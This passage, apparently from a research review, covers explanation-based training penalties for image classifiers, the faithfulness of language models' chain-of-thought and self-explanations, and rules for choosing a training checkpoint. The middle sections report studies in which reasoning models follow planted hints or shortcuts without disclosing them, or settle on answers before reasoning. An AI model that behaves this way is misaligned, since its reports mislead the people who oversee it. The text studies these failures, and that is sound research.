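| 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.916 |

The alternating method improved accuracy by 18.5 points with 50 training images but by only 7 with 1,000. When 90% of the 1,000 images came from one class, it didn't help. This pattern fits the idea that explanations help most when the network can't learn enough from labels alone. But no study here directly tested the effect of the starting point by applying the same penalty to both untrained and fully trained networks.

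The apparent drop in accuracy can also depend on the test images. If a network relies on a hospital's timestamp, a penalty that removes this reliance will lower its accuracy on images from the same hospital and may raise it on images from other hospitals. A drop in accuracy on ordinary validation data could therefore mean that the penalty is working.

These studies don't show whether training with an explanation loss is better than keeping an earlier checkpoint from ordinary training. To test this fairly, one would compare the penalised network with an ordinary checkpoint of the same accuracy. For example, the contrastive networks on the ImageNet subset reached 85.9%, and an ordinary network probably passed through that accuracy on its way to 89.2%. If its maps were just as good at that point, the contrastive loss would have no advantage.

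### Satisfying the loss without changing what the network uses

A network can satisfy an explanation loss and still rely on the wrong feature. Suppose that a shortcut $s$ is 1 in images of one class and −1 in images of the other, and that the network computes

$$f(s)=\tanh(10s).$$

The output depends entirely on the shortcut, switching from almost −1 to almost 1. But the function's slope is less than one ten-millionth at both values that occur in the data, so a penalty on input gradients has almost no effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would reveal the shortcut. Researchers should therefore check a trained network with a different explainer from the one in the loss. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both in the loss and to check the networks, so their more concentrated maps don't show that the networks relied more on the marked areas.

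A network can also reduce a gradient penalty by shrinking all its logits, which changes neither its answers nor its relative reliance on each feature. The prediction loss counteracts this because it rewards confidence in correct answers, but with a large $\lambda$ the penalty can outweigh the prediction loss.

Viviano and colleagues tested whether correcting a network's attribution maps also corrects the network. They made images with one or two crosses, which determined the class, and added a small box whose position also revealed the class. In the validation images, the box's position indicated the opposite class. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0 on these images, meaning it ranked them in exactly the wrong order. GradMask and a similar gradient penalty moved the attribution away from the box and prevented this failure, although training was unstable and never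 reached the best performance. The penalties must have changed what these networks used. Across the runs, networks with better maps also generalised better.

This link largely disappeared on chest X-rays. Viviano and colleagues arranged the training data so that a disease was associated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, then changed that association in the test data. Penalties based on experts' masks helped the networks generalise, but networks whose maps agreed better with the masks did not consistently generalise better.

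The reverse can also happen. The researchers trained another network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses, so it could not learn what the box meant. It classified the complete images well, yet its integrated-gradients maps still highlighted the box. The box may have shifted the logits a little without changing the answer. A penalty based on this map would have counted against a network that already used the right rule.

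Tao and Shokri test networks on new images that share only the intended rule with the training images, such as the plain triangles and circles, so they don't need saliency maps. On these images, the gradient penalty gave higher accuracy than training on labels alone at two of the four sizes in the table and lower accuracy at the other two. In another task, networks learned from 50 triangles to judge whether a shape pointed up or down and were then tested on pentagons. There the penalty lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 59.6%. A comparable test for Faruqui and Dubey's X-ray networks would be to alter the image outside the radiologists' boxes and measure whether the predictions change less than those of an ordinary network.

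## Do language models' own explanations become more faithful with training?

When a language model explains its answer in words, it generates the explanation itself, so training can change its explanations and its answers separately. For example, a model could learn to end every reply with "I relied on your hint" while giving the same answers as before. It could also learn to follow hints without changing what it writes about them. An explainer such as integrated gradients instead applies a fixed formula to the model, so its attributions change during training only if the model's function changes.

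Rewarding correct answers has made explanations more faithful in some training runs and less faithful in others. Training directly on explanations usually makes them more faithful, though mainly for the kinds of explanation and hint in the training data. Most of the evidence suggests that accuracy and faithfulness respond to different training signals.

### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

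Most tests change the prompt and check whether the explanation reflects the effect on the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly". Nothing else in the prompt changed, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. The researchers also insert hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

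Let $I=1$ if the insertion changes the answer and $M=1$ if the explanation mentions it. In a faithful model, $M$ equals $I$. Let TPR be the share of influential insertions that the model's explanations mention, and TNR the share of non-influential ones that they leave out.

Researchers combine these shares in different ways. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, multiply TPR by TNR and have another language model judge the text. Cheah and colleagues use the correlation between $I$ and $M$. The table shows the scores of an invented model that mentions 60 of 100 influential insertions and 10 of 100 non-influential ones.

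| Score | Invented model | Mentions half at random | Never mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR × TNR | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation of $I$ and $M$ | 0.52 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |

Some studies report only how often the model mentions hints that it followed. That figure can change between checkpoints just because the model follows hints on different questions. Suppose a model mentions the hint in 60% of the easy questions where it follows one and in 20% of the hard ones. An early checkpoint that follows hints on 100 easy and 100 hard questions scores 40%. A later checkpoint that follows them on only 20 easy questions and the same 100 hard ones scores 27%, even though the rates for easy and hard questions haven't changed.

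*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper found that a test that counts such omissions as unfaithful marked at least 80% of cases as unfaithful for every model, dataset and hint it tried.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards them for a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning. Faithfulness often improves early in this training and then levels off or declines, according to Xiong and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and a later paper by Guan and colleagues.

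They tested this by training two small reasoning models for 800 steps on different kinds of problems. The table shows the average change in TPR × TNR on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
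| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between early and late training is probably smaller than it looks. The early gain is measured up to the highest score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is measured from that same score, which is probably high partly by luck.

Faithfulness correlated only weakly with accuracy, and the sign of the correlation varied with the model and the subject. Training on instruction following alone made the smaller model's reasoning more faithful but substantially lowered its overall performance. Xiong and colleagues found that gains in faithfulness came with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. They warn that a model might score well on hint tests because it depends heavily on the prompt, even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer.

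Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that a model's explanations became less faithful during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to test questions at successive checkpoints. When the model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint less often as training went on. In a second run, they changed the update rule so that only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the weight changes. Accuracy without hints was the same as in the ordinary run, and the model followed wrong hints about as often, but it kept mentioning them explicitly at a stable rate.

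The two runs had the same accuracy but different trends in faithfulness, which is the clearest evidence that accuracy doesn't determine faithfulness. A looser measure of mentions rose to about 0.9 in the second run, but it may overcount them. In the arithmetic experiment, it counts any reasoning that contains the hinted value. When a model follows a hint, that value is also its answer, so reasoning that merely states the answer would count as mentioning the hint.

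The arithmetic experiment also shows how a model rewarded for accuracy can learn a shortcut. Every question came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75% as the model increasingly followed the guess, but it seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and record the probability $p_k$ of the model's final answer. Causal importance is the average difference between this probability and the one after the full reasoning:

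$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason.

They also measured sufficiency, or how often another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the question and reasoning together. They compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning on each of 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with gains in causal importance (0.17). Sufficiency is weaker evidence of faithfulness than causal importance, because a clear justification that the model never used would also score well.

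To find out why causal importance was often low, Yu and colleagues trained the model on the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the version trained without reasoning did about as well as the one that reasoned. If a model can earn the reward without using its reasoning, training does little to make it rely on that reasoning.

Other studies also find that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that a model can reason faithfully to a wrong answer or unfaithfully to a correct one. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful improvement in faithfulness with standard rewards, but it compares reasoning steps with a reference solution, which tests whether the steps are correct more than whether the model used them.

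Comparisons of finished models can look more encouraging. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue influenced the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. But the two models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

### When accurate self-reports appear late

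*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) followed self-reports through a single training run. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, but the training examples showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

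They compared the hidden weights $p$, the weights $\hat p$ that best explain the model's choices, and the weights $\tilde p$ that the model reports. Decision performance is the correlation between $\hat p$ and $p$. Faithfulness is the correlation between $\hat p$ and $\tilde p$, so a model that had learned the wrong preferences could still report them faithfully.

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
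|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both measures rose, but most of the gain in faithfulness came after the model had learned to choose well, even though training never included self-reports. Stopping at checkpoint 1,000 would have produced a model that chose fairly well but gave misleading self-reports.

This run may not be typical, because Atkinson and colleagues chose its settings from 15 combinations by the average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps, which favours runs whose reports become accurate. In a separate comparison, Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights also reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their reports did not become faithful, and faithfulness became negative in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. With Gemma-4-31B, the two measures rose together in some runs, but in others faithfulness stayed low,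 sometimes at 0.3 or less with a decision performance of at least 0.9.

Faithfulness also depended on where in the network the model learned the task. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-weight model, its reports were much more faithful than when they trained every layer. Faithfulness also stayed fairly high throughout training when they let the 32-billion-weight model reason before answering, so the low score at checkpoint 1,000 applies only to reports without reasoning.

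### Training on three styles of explanation

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, to explain their own text classifications in three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the most important word. In the redaction style, it rewrites the text with that word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it changes a word in a way that should change the classification. The researchers then edited the text as the explanation suggested, gave it back to the model, and counted the explanation as faithful if the classification changed.

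To make training examples, they blanked out each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They built explanations around this word and trained a separate model for each style and task. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts (Sentiment140), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AGNews).

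| Style and task | Faithfulness, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Faithfulness, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, sentiment | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.737 → 0.804 | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.712 → 0.788 |
| Attribution, SNLI | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.760 → 0.685 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.814 → 0.653 |
| Attribution, news | 0.248 → 0.199 | 0.750 → 0.532 | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.815 → 0.597 |
| Redaction, sentiment | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.737 → 0.780 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.712 → 0.773 |
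| Redaction, SNLI | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.760 → 0.706 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.814 → 0.703 |
| Redaction, news | 0.237 → 0.323 | 0.750 → 0.743 | 0.149 → 0.265 | 0.815 → 0.807 |
| Counterfactual, sentiment | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.737 → 0.700 | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.712 → 0.795 |
| Counterfactual, SNLI | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.760 → 0.740 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.814 → 0.698 |
| Counterfactual, news | 0.087 → 0.249 | 0.750 → 0.634 | 0.049 → 0.417 | 0.815 → 0.818 |

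Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 settings, but accuracy fell in 12. With almost 5,000 test examples per task, the falls of 22 points on news are far too large to be due to chance, although Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not drop significantly.

Some low scores are close to the best possible, because often no single word can change the classification. On the two-class sentiment task, the researchers' search finds a word that changes the classification whenever one exists. Such a word existed in only 34% of the examples for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, so these are the highest possible scores. After training, the models' own attributions scored 30% and 26%.

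Training the models on correct labels instead raised accuracy to about 0.9 on every task. Faithfulness fell in 12 of 18 settings and never rose by more than 0.04. This suggests that better accuracy alone doesn't make explanations more faithful, but the test may exaggerate the difference. The model's confidence affects this test, as it does the deletion test, so changing one word may sway a less accurate classifier more easily. The clearest gain is therefore for counterfactuals on news with the larger model, where faithfulness rose from 0.049 to 0.417 and accuracy stayed the same.

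Gains from training on attributions carried over best to new tasks. After training on sentiment, the larger model's attributions improved by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on news, less than the 0.115 on sentiment. Training on redactions or counterfactuals did not reliably help on new tasks. Within a task, training on one explanation style often improved the others.

### Training a model to name its sources

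Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained models to end each answer with a line naming any outside information that the answer depended on, or "none". To test whether a user's suggestion mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. If the model had followed the suggestion, they counted it as influential when the model gave the same answer at most once in those four tries, and as non-influential when it did so at least three times. They left out cases where it did so exactly twice. If the model had not followed the suggestion, they counted it as non-influential.

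These labels contain some noise. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time even without the suggestion, it has a 5/16 (31%) chance of giving it at most once in four tries, and the suggestion will then count as influential.

The researchers kept each model's own reasoning and answers as training examples and corrected only the final line. The table shows the results for user suggestions.

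| Model | Balanced accuracy of the final line | Answer accuracy, wrong suggestion | Answer accuracy, correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.74 → 0.87 |

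Eleven untrained frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of such questions. The trained models' scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scores 0.76 to 0.89. This rule does no better than chance on answers that match the suggestion. When Zhou, Sang and colleagues counted only those answers, training still raised the scores of the first three models in the table from 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82.

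Answer accuracy hardly fell, probably because the training examples included the models' own answers. When the researchers trained only on the final line, the model gave no answer in 109 of 120 responses. Doi and colleagues also computed the loss only on the explanations, which may be why their models became less accurate.

The skill carried over only partly to kinds of information not used in training. Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy also rose by 0.24 for question metadata and 0.11 for claims of expertise, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Training on user suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. When the researchers instead taught the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, balanced accuracy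 reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer.

### Rewarding faithfulness

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for mentioning an inserted word or hint exactly when it had changed the answer. For user hints, the correlation between whether the hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. If each happens in half the cases, a correlation of 0.664 means both happen or neither does in 83% of cases.

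These results need checking. The paper gives the same two scores for a different method, which trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether the final test used the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If it used the original model's, the explanations may describe the model as it was before training. The researchers did not measure the effect on task accuracy. Scores reached 0.691 on new datasets, but Llama3.1-8B scored only 0.178 when they trained it on inserted words and tested it on user hints.

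A faithfulness reward can also fail to improve faithfulness. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its decisions depended on its reasoning, but found no measurable gain over rewarding accuracy alone. This may be because a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text contains. Results also varied more between three runs with the same accuracy reward than between different rewards, so a small gain in a single run is weak evidence.

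Yu and colleagues had more success when they added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for correct answers. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Accuracy did rise along with causal importance and sufficiency when they first trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They chose eight tasks on which reasoning had mattered little and left the final answers out of the solutions. Training on 512 solutions rather than none raised causal importance after reinforcement learning from about 0.05 to about 0.4, sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.75, and accuracy from about 0.3 to about 0.6. But the model learned from the solutions how to do the tasks as well as how to write out its steps. Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency alone left accuracy about the same, so the gain probably came from learning better methods,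 not from more faithful reasoning.

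## How can a checkpoint be chosen when the two criteria disagree?

A researcher who has measured accuracy and explanation quality at every epoch still needs a rule for choosing a checkpoint, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same run. In the invented five-epoch run used to show how a correlation can mislead, accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.76 over the last three epochs, while explanation quality fell from 0.66 to 0.64 to 0.62. Epochs 1 and 2 were worse on both measures. The table shows what each rule requires and which of these checkpoints it selects.

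| Rule | What it needs besides the two scores | Epoch chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | Nothing | 5 |
| Best explanations | Nothing | 3 |
| Weighted sum | A weight | 4, with equal weights |
| Sum of standardised scores | A weight and a set of epochs to standardise over | 3, with equal weights |
| Accuracy floor, then best explanations | The largest acceptable loss of accuracy | 4, if the loss may be two points |
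| Pareto front | Someone to make the final choice | 3, 4 and 5 all remain |
| Low explanation drift | Attributions for the same inputs at every epoch, and a threshold | 3, if drift falls steadily and the threshold is its median |

In the formulas below, $a_t$ is the validation accuracy of the checkpoint from epoch $t$, and $q_t$ is its explanation quality on the validation data. Higher is better for both.

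### Accuracy alone

The simplest rule keeps the checkpoint

$$t^*=\arg\max_t a_t .$$

Choosing the checkpoint by predictive accuracy alone makes sense when nobody will read the explanations, or when the only available measure of their quality is too unreliable to influence the choice.

Researchers test the checkpoint with the best validation result even when their aim is to improve explanations. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) does this for all its medical-image classifiers, which are trained to bring their Grad-CAM maps closer to annotated regions. Their validation accuracy levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. On a plateau like this, choosing among the leading epochs by explanation quality might not reduce accuracy at all.

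### A weighted sum

Jia and colleagues propose the score

$$S_t=\alpha\,a_t+(1-\alpha)\,q_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, epochs 3, 4 and 5 of the invented run score 0.680, 0.695 and 0.690, so epoch 4 wins narrowly. The weight sets a rate of exchange, because losing one point of accuracy is worthwhile only if explanation quality rises by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ points. In this run, epoch 3 wins when $\alpha$ is below 2/7, epoch 5 wins when it is above 2/3, and epoch 4 wins in between.

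The rule suits someone who can say how much accuracy they would give up for a given improvement in explanations. That is hard when explanation quality is measured as an AUC, since few people know what an extra 0.02 would mean to a user. The rule also requires annotated validation images if the measure is plausibility, although pseudo-boxes can sometimes replace the annotations.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the weighted sum could find a checkpoint with higher test accuracy when validation images are scarce. They randomly split their 534 tree images into 20% for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. They trained each of their seven networks for 50 epochs and scored every checkpoint with Guided Grad-CAM maps, using eleven weights from 0 to 1. They repeated this ten times. The table shows the average test accuracy, in per cent, of the chosen checkpoints.

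| Network | Accuracy alone ($\alpha=1$) | Best of the eleven weights | $\alpha=0.8$ | Explanations alone ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18 | 82.06 | 82.06 | 79.95 |
| DenseNet | 82.42 | 83.24 | 83.24 | 81.37 |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20 | 82.50 | 82.50 | 76.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72 | 83.08 | 82.99 | 83.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43 | 83.68 | 83.49 | 82.64 |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01 | 82.01 | 81.54 | 77.28 |
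| VGG-11 | 84.42 | 84.78 | 84.45 | 83.71 |

Choosing checkpoints with the best weight beat choosing by accuracy alone for six of the seven networks, but always by less than one percentage point. AlexNet gained the most, 0.88 points, which is about three of the 374 test images. Jia and colleagues also report that the chosen checkpoints gave consistently better explanations on the test set.

The comparison favours the weighted sum, because Jia and colleagues identified the best weight for each network from the test results. One of the eleven weights counts only accuracy, so the best weight can't do worse than accuracy alone, and small random differences would make it look better for most networks. The best weight also varied from 0 for ResNet-18 to 1 for SqueezeNet. Using 0.8 for every network would have gained 0.27 points on average, but that weight was also identified as the best from the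 test results.

Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. With about 53 validation images, each image changes accuracy by 1.9 points, so many checkpoints probably had the same validation accuracy. At a weight of 0.9, the AUC would have to differ by 0.17 to outweigh a single image, so explanation quality did little except break ties. The average gain at that weight was still 0.20 points. The paper doesn't say how ties were broken when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy alone, and a different tie-break, such as the lower validation loss, might have worked just as well.

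Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. They chose AlexNet checkpoints by explanation quality alone and varied how many validation images had expert annotations. The chosen checkpoints averaged 82.3% on the test set when 10% of the images (about five) were annotated, and 79.9% when all of them were. Jia and colleagues conclude that a few annotations are enough to help. But more annotations should make the measure of explanation quality more precise, so the better result with five images was probably luck.

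They also correlated the weighted score with test accuracy over all 50 checkpoints. For every network, the correlation was highest at a weight between 0.6 and 0.9, though for ResNet-50 the highest correlation was only 0.857, compared with 0.855 for accuracy alone. For SqueezeNet, the correlation was highest at a weight of 0.8, yet accuracy alone chose the better checkpoints. This can happen because selection depends only on which checkpoint ranks first, while the correlation depends on all 50.

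teex's *Leveraging explanation quality for model selection*, a tutorial for a software library that scores explanations, repeats the procedure on photographs of four breeds of cat and dog. The correlation with test accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.1 for SqueezeNet, 0.3 for a ResNet-18 with random starting weights and 1 for a pretrained ResNet-18. For the pretrained ResNet-18, explanation quality alone had a correlation of −0.33 with test accuracy. However, the tutorial's code trains new networks for every weight, so the differences between weights partly reflect chance differences between training runs. It also freezes all but the last layer of the ResNet-18 with random weights, which therefore learns very little. These results can't show which weight is best.

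### Standardised scores

Standardising both criteria first seems to avoid the problem of comparing their units. For each criterion, the researcher subtracts the mean over the run and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$Z_t=\frac{a_t-\bar a}{\sigma_a}+\frac{q_t-\bar q}{\sigma_q}.$$

The next table compares this score with the equal-weight sum of the raw values. The last column standardises over epochs 3 to 5 only.

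| Epoch | Raw sum ($\alpha=0.5$) | Standardised over all epochs | Standardised over epochs 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | −3.66 | |
| 2 | 0.550 | −0.46 | |
| 3 | 0.680 | 1.56 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 1.12 | −0.34 |

The raw sum picks epoch 4, but the standardised sum over all epochs picks epoch 3. Subtracting the means lowers every checkpoint's score by the same amount, so it can't change the choice. Dividing by the standard deviations can, because it has the same effect as a raw weighted sum with

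$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_a+\sigma_q}.$$

Accuracy varied almost four times as much as explanation quality over the run ($\sigma_a$ is 0.213 and $\sigma_q$ is 0.056), so standardising makes a point of accuracy count for about a quarter as much as a point of explanation quality. This gives accuracy a weight of 0.21, and epoch 3 wins when that weight is below 2/7.

Most of the variation in accuracy comes from epochs 1 and 2, which nobody would choose. Without them, the weight on accuracy rises to 0.38 and epoch 4 scores highest, so the result depends on how many poor early checkpoints the researcher saved. Rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1 causes the same problem. Over all five epochs, accuracy then gets a weight of 0.22 and epoch 3 scores highest.

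Standardising is easier to defend when the units come from outside the run. For example, a researcher could divide each criterion by its typical difference between networks trained with different random seeds. Adding or removing early checkpoints would then not change the scaling.

Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, used standardised scores to choose an epoch for a language model that both classifies a text and explains its answer. One part of the model gives a probability, such as the probability that a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Another part writes an explanation followed by a label. For each checkpoint, they computed

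$$S_{\text{quality}}=z(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{cls}})+z(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{align}})+z(\kappa),$$

where $z$ standardises a measure over all the checkpoints. The first term measures how well the probabilities predict the true outcome. The second measures how well they predict the label that the model writes. The third, Cohen's kappa, measures how often the two parts choose the same label, corrected for chance agreement. Out of 20 epochs, this score selected epoch 5 for predicting death within 30 days and also for predicting it within 90 days.

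Choosing a checkpoint by classification alone could have produced a model that couldn't explain anything. In a preliminary run that trained the model only to classify, agreement between its two outputs fell from the start, and after epoch 11 the model wrote almost nothing but gibberish.

However, two of the three terms measure agreement, so agreement counts twice as much as correct classification. Neither agreement term measures faithfulness, since a model can write the label that matches its probability and give reasons it never used. A few collapsed checkpoints would also distort the score by increasing the standard deviation of the agreement measures, which would make differences between the usable checkpoints count for less.

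### An accuracy floor

An accuracy floor makes accuracy a requirement and then chooses the best explanations among the checkpoints that meet it:

$$C_\delta=\{t: a_t\ge \max_s a_s-\delta\},\qquad t^*=\arg\max_{t\in C_\delta} q_t .$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. In the invented run, a loss of two points sets the minimum accuracy at 0.74. Epochs 4 and 5 qualify, and epoch 4 is the better choice because its explanations are better. Any $\delta$ from one point up to just under six gives the same result. With a smaller $\delta$, only epoch 5 qualifies, and with a larger one, epoch 3 also qualifies.

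This rule never adds accuracy to explanation quality, so the two don't need a common scale. Doubling every explanation score, or replacing the scores with ranks, doesn't change which checkpoint is chosen. The rule therefore works even with measures whose units mean little, such as the consistency measures for genomic networks. It suits most cases in which accuracy has priority, because the user only has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and accuracy is measured in units that are easy to understand.

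Research on calibration shows that selecting checkpoints without an accuracy floor can produce very inaccurate classifiers. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied classifiers trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs, and tested on a new kind, such as drawings. They saved 51 checkpoints in each run, from step 0 to step 5,000. On OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects, the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error on validation images was step 0 in 94.4% of runs. Checkpoints chosen this way classified only 2.55% of the new images correctly on average.

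The untrained network scored best because its confidence was as low as its accuracy. A network that gives each of OfficeHome's 65 classes a probability of about 1/65 will be right about 1/65 of the time, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. Liu and colleagues avoided this collapse by using the negative log-likelihood, which also rewards a high probability for the correct class.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) reports a similar failure in software that detects computer intrusions. The rule was to choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on harmless activity, which doesn't measure how well a network recognises attacks. It selected the first available checkpoint for six networks with a linear encoder. Graph networks had a large advantage over the linear ones under this rule, but the averages were much closer with the final checkpoints.

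A stability or sparseness score could fail in the same way, because neither depends on whether the predictions are right. Suppose that a barely trained network computes

$$f(x)=0.001\,x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the brightness of one corner pixel. Its input gradient is identical for every image, so its max-sensitivity is zero. All the attribution falls on one pixel, so the map is also as sparse as possible. It is even a faithful explanation, but of a network that can't classify anything.

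Real networks are rarely this simple at the start. Random weights usually spread the gradient over many pixels, so a sparseness score might not favour step 0. But a network whose output barely responds to the image can easily get a low stability score, especially if researchers don't rescale the attributions. Faithfulness measures also need to be paired with a minimum accuracy, since choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the least accurate checkpoints of Wang, Yao and colleagues' graph networks.

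Liu and colleagues prevented the collapse by considering only checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy. They ranked these by negative log-likelihood and a calibration error averaged over the classes. Over 360 runs on two datasets, this method gave slightly better calibration on the new kind of image than choosing by accuracy alone. Accuracy on those images changed by +0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50.

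The floor limits the accuracy loss only on the validation images. Liu and colleagues also had 180 runs on a third dataset, which they had used to develop the method. In 76 of the 540 runs across all three datasets, the chosen checkpoint was at least one point less accurate on the new kind of image than the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

### How far below the best accuracy should the floor be?

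A larger accuracy tolerance leaves more checkpoints to choose from. In Liu and colleagues' runs, a tolerance of 0.1 points left an average of 1.3 checkpoints, 0.5 points left 3.9, and 1 point left 9.7. When only one checkpoint is eligible, the rule gives the same result as choosing by accuracy alone.

A sensible minimum width is the sampling error in the difference between two checkpoints. Suppose that there are 1,000 validation images and that exactly one of the two checkpoints is right on 10% of them. If the checkpoints are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is

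$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1000}}=0.01,$$

or one percentage point. A tolerance of one or two points would then mostly admit checkpoints that the validation set can't reliably distinguish from the best one.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about accuracy on the whole population from which the validation images come. For one validation set of $n$ images and $T$ checkpoints, it holds with probability at least $1-\beta$ that every eligible checkpoint is within

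$$\delta+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2T/\beta)}{2n}}$$

of the best checkpoint's true accuracy. With 1,000 images, 50 checkpoints and $\beta=0.05$, the second term is 12.3 percentage points. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual loss will usually be far smaller, but it is too loose to help anyone decide between a tolerance of one point and two. It also assumes that the validation images played no part in training.

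Researchers should not standardise accuracy and explanation quality again using only the eligible checkpoints. Epochs 4 and 5 of the invented run would then tie, because each is best on one criterion and worst on the other. With only two candidates, rescaling hides the size of the differences between them, which are one point of accuracy and two points of explanation quality. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem for their two reliability measures and warn that this kind of rescaling can magnify very small differences.

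An accuracy floor set relative to the best checkpoint can still admit poor classifiers if the whole run went badly. An application that needs 90% accuracy should have a fixed floor of 90%. If no checkpoint reaches that floor, better explanations don't justify using one that falls short.

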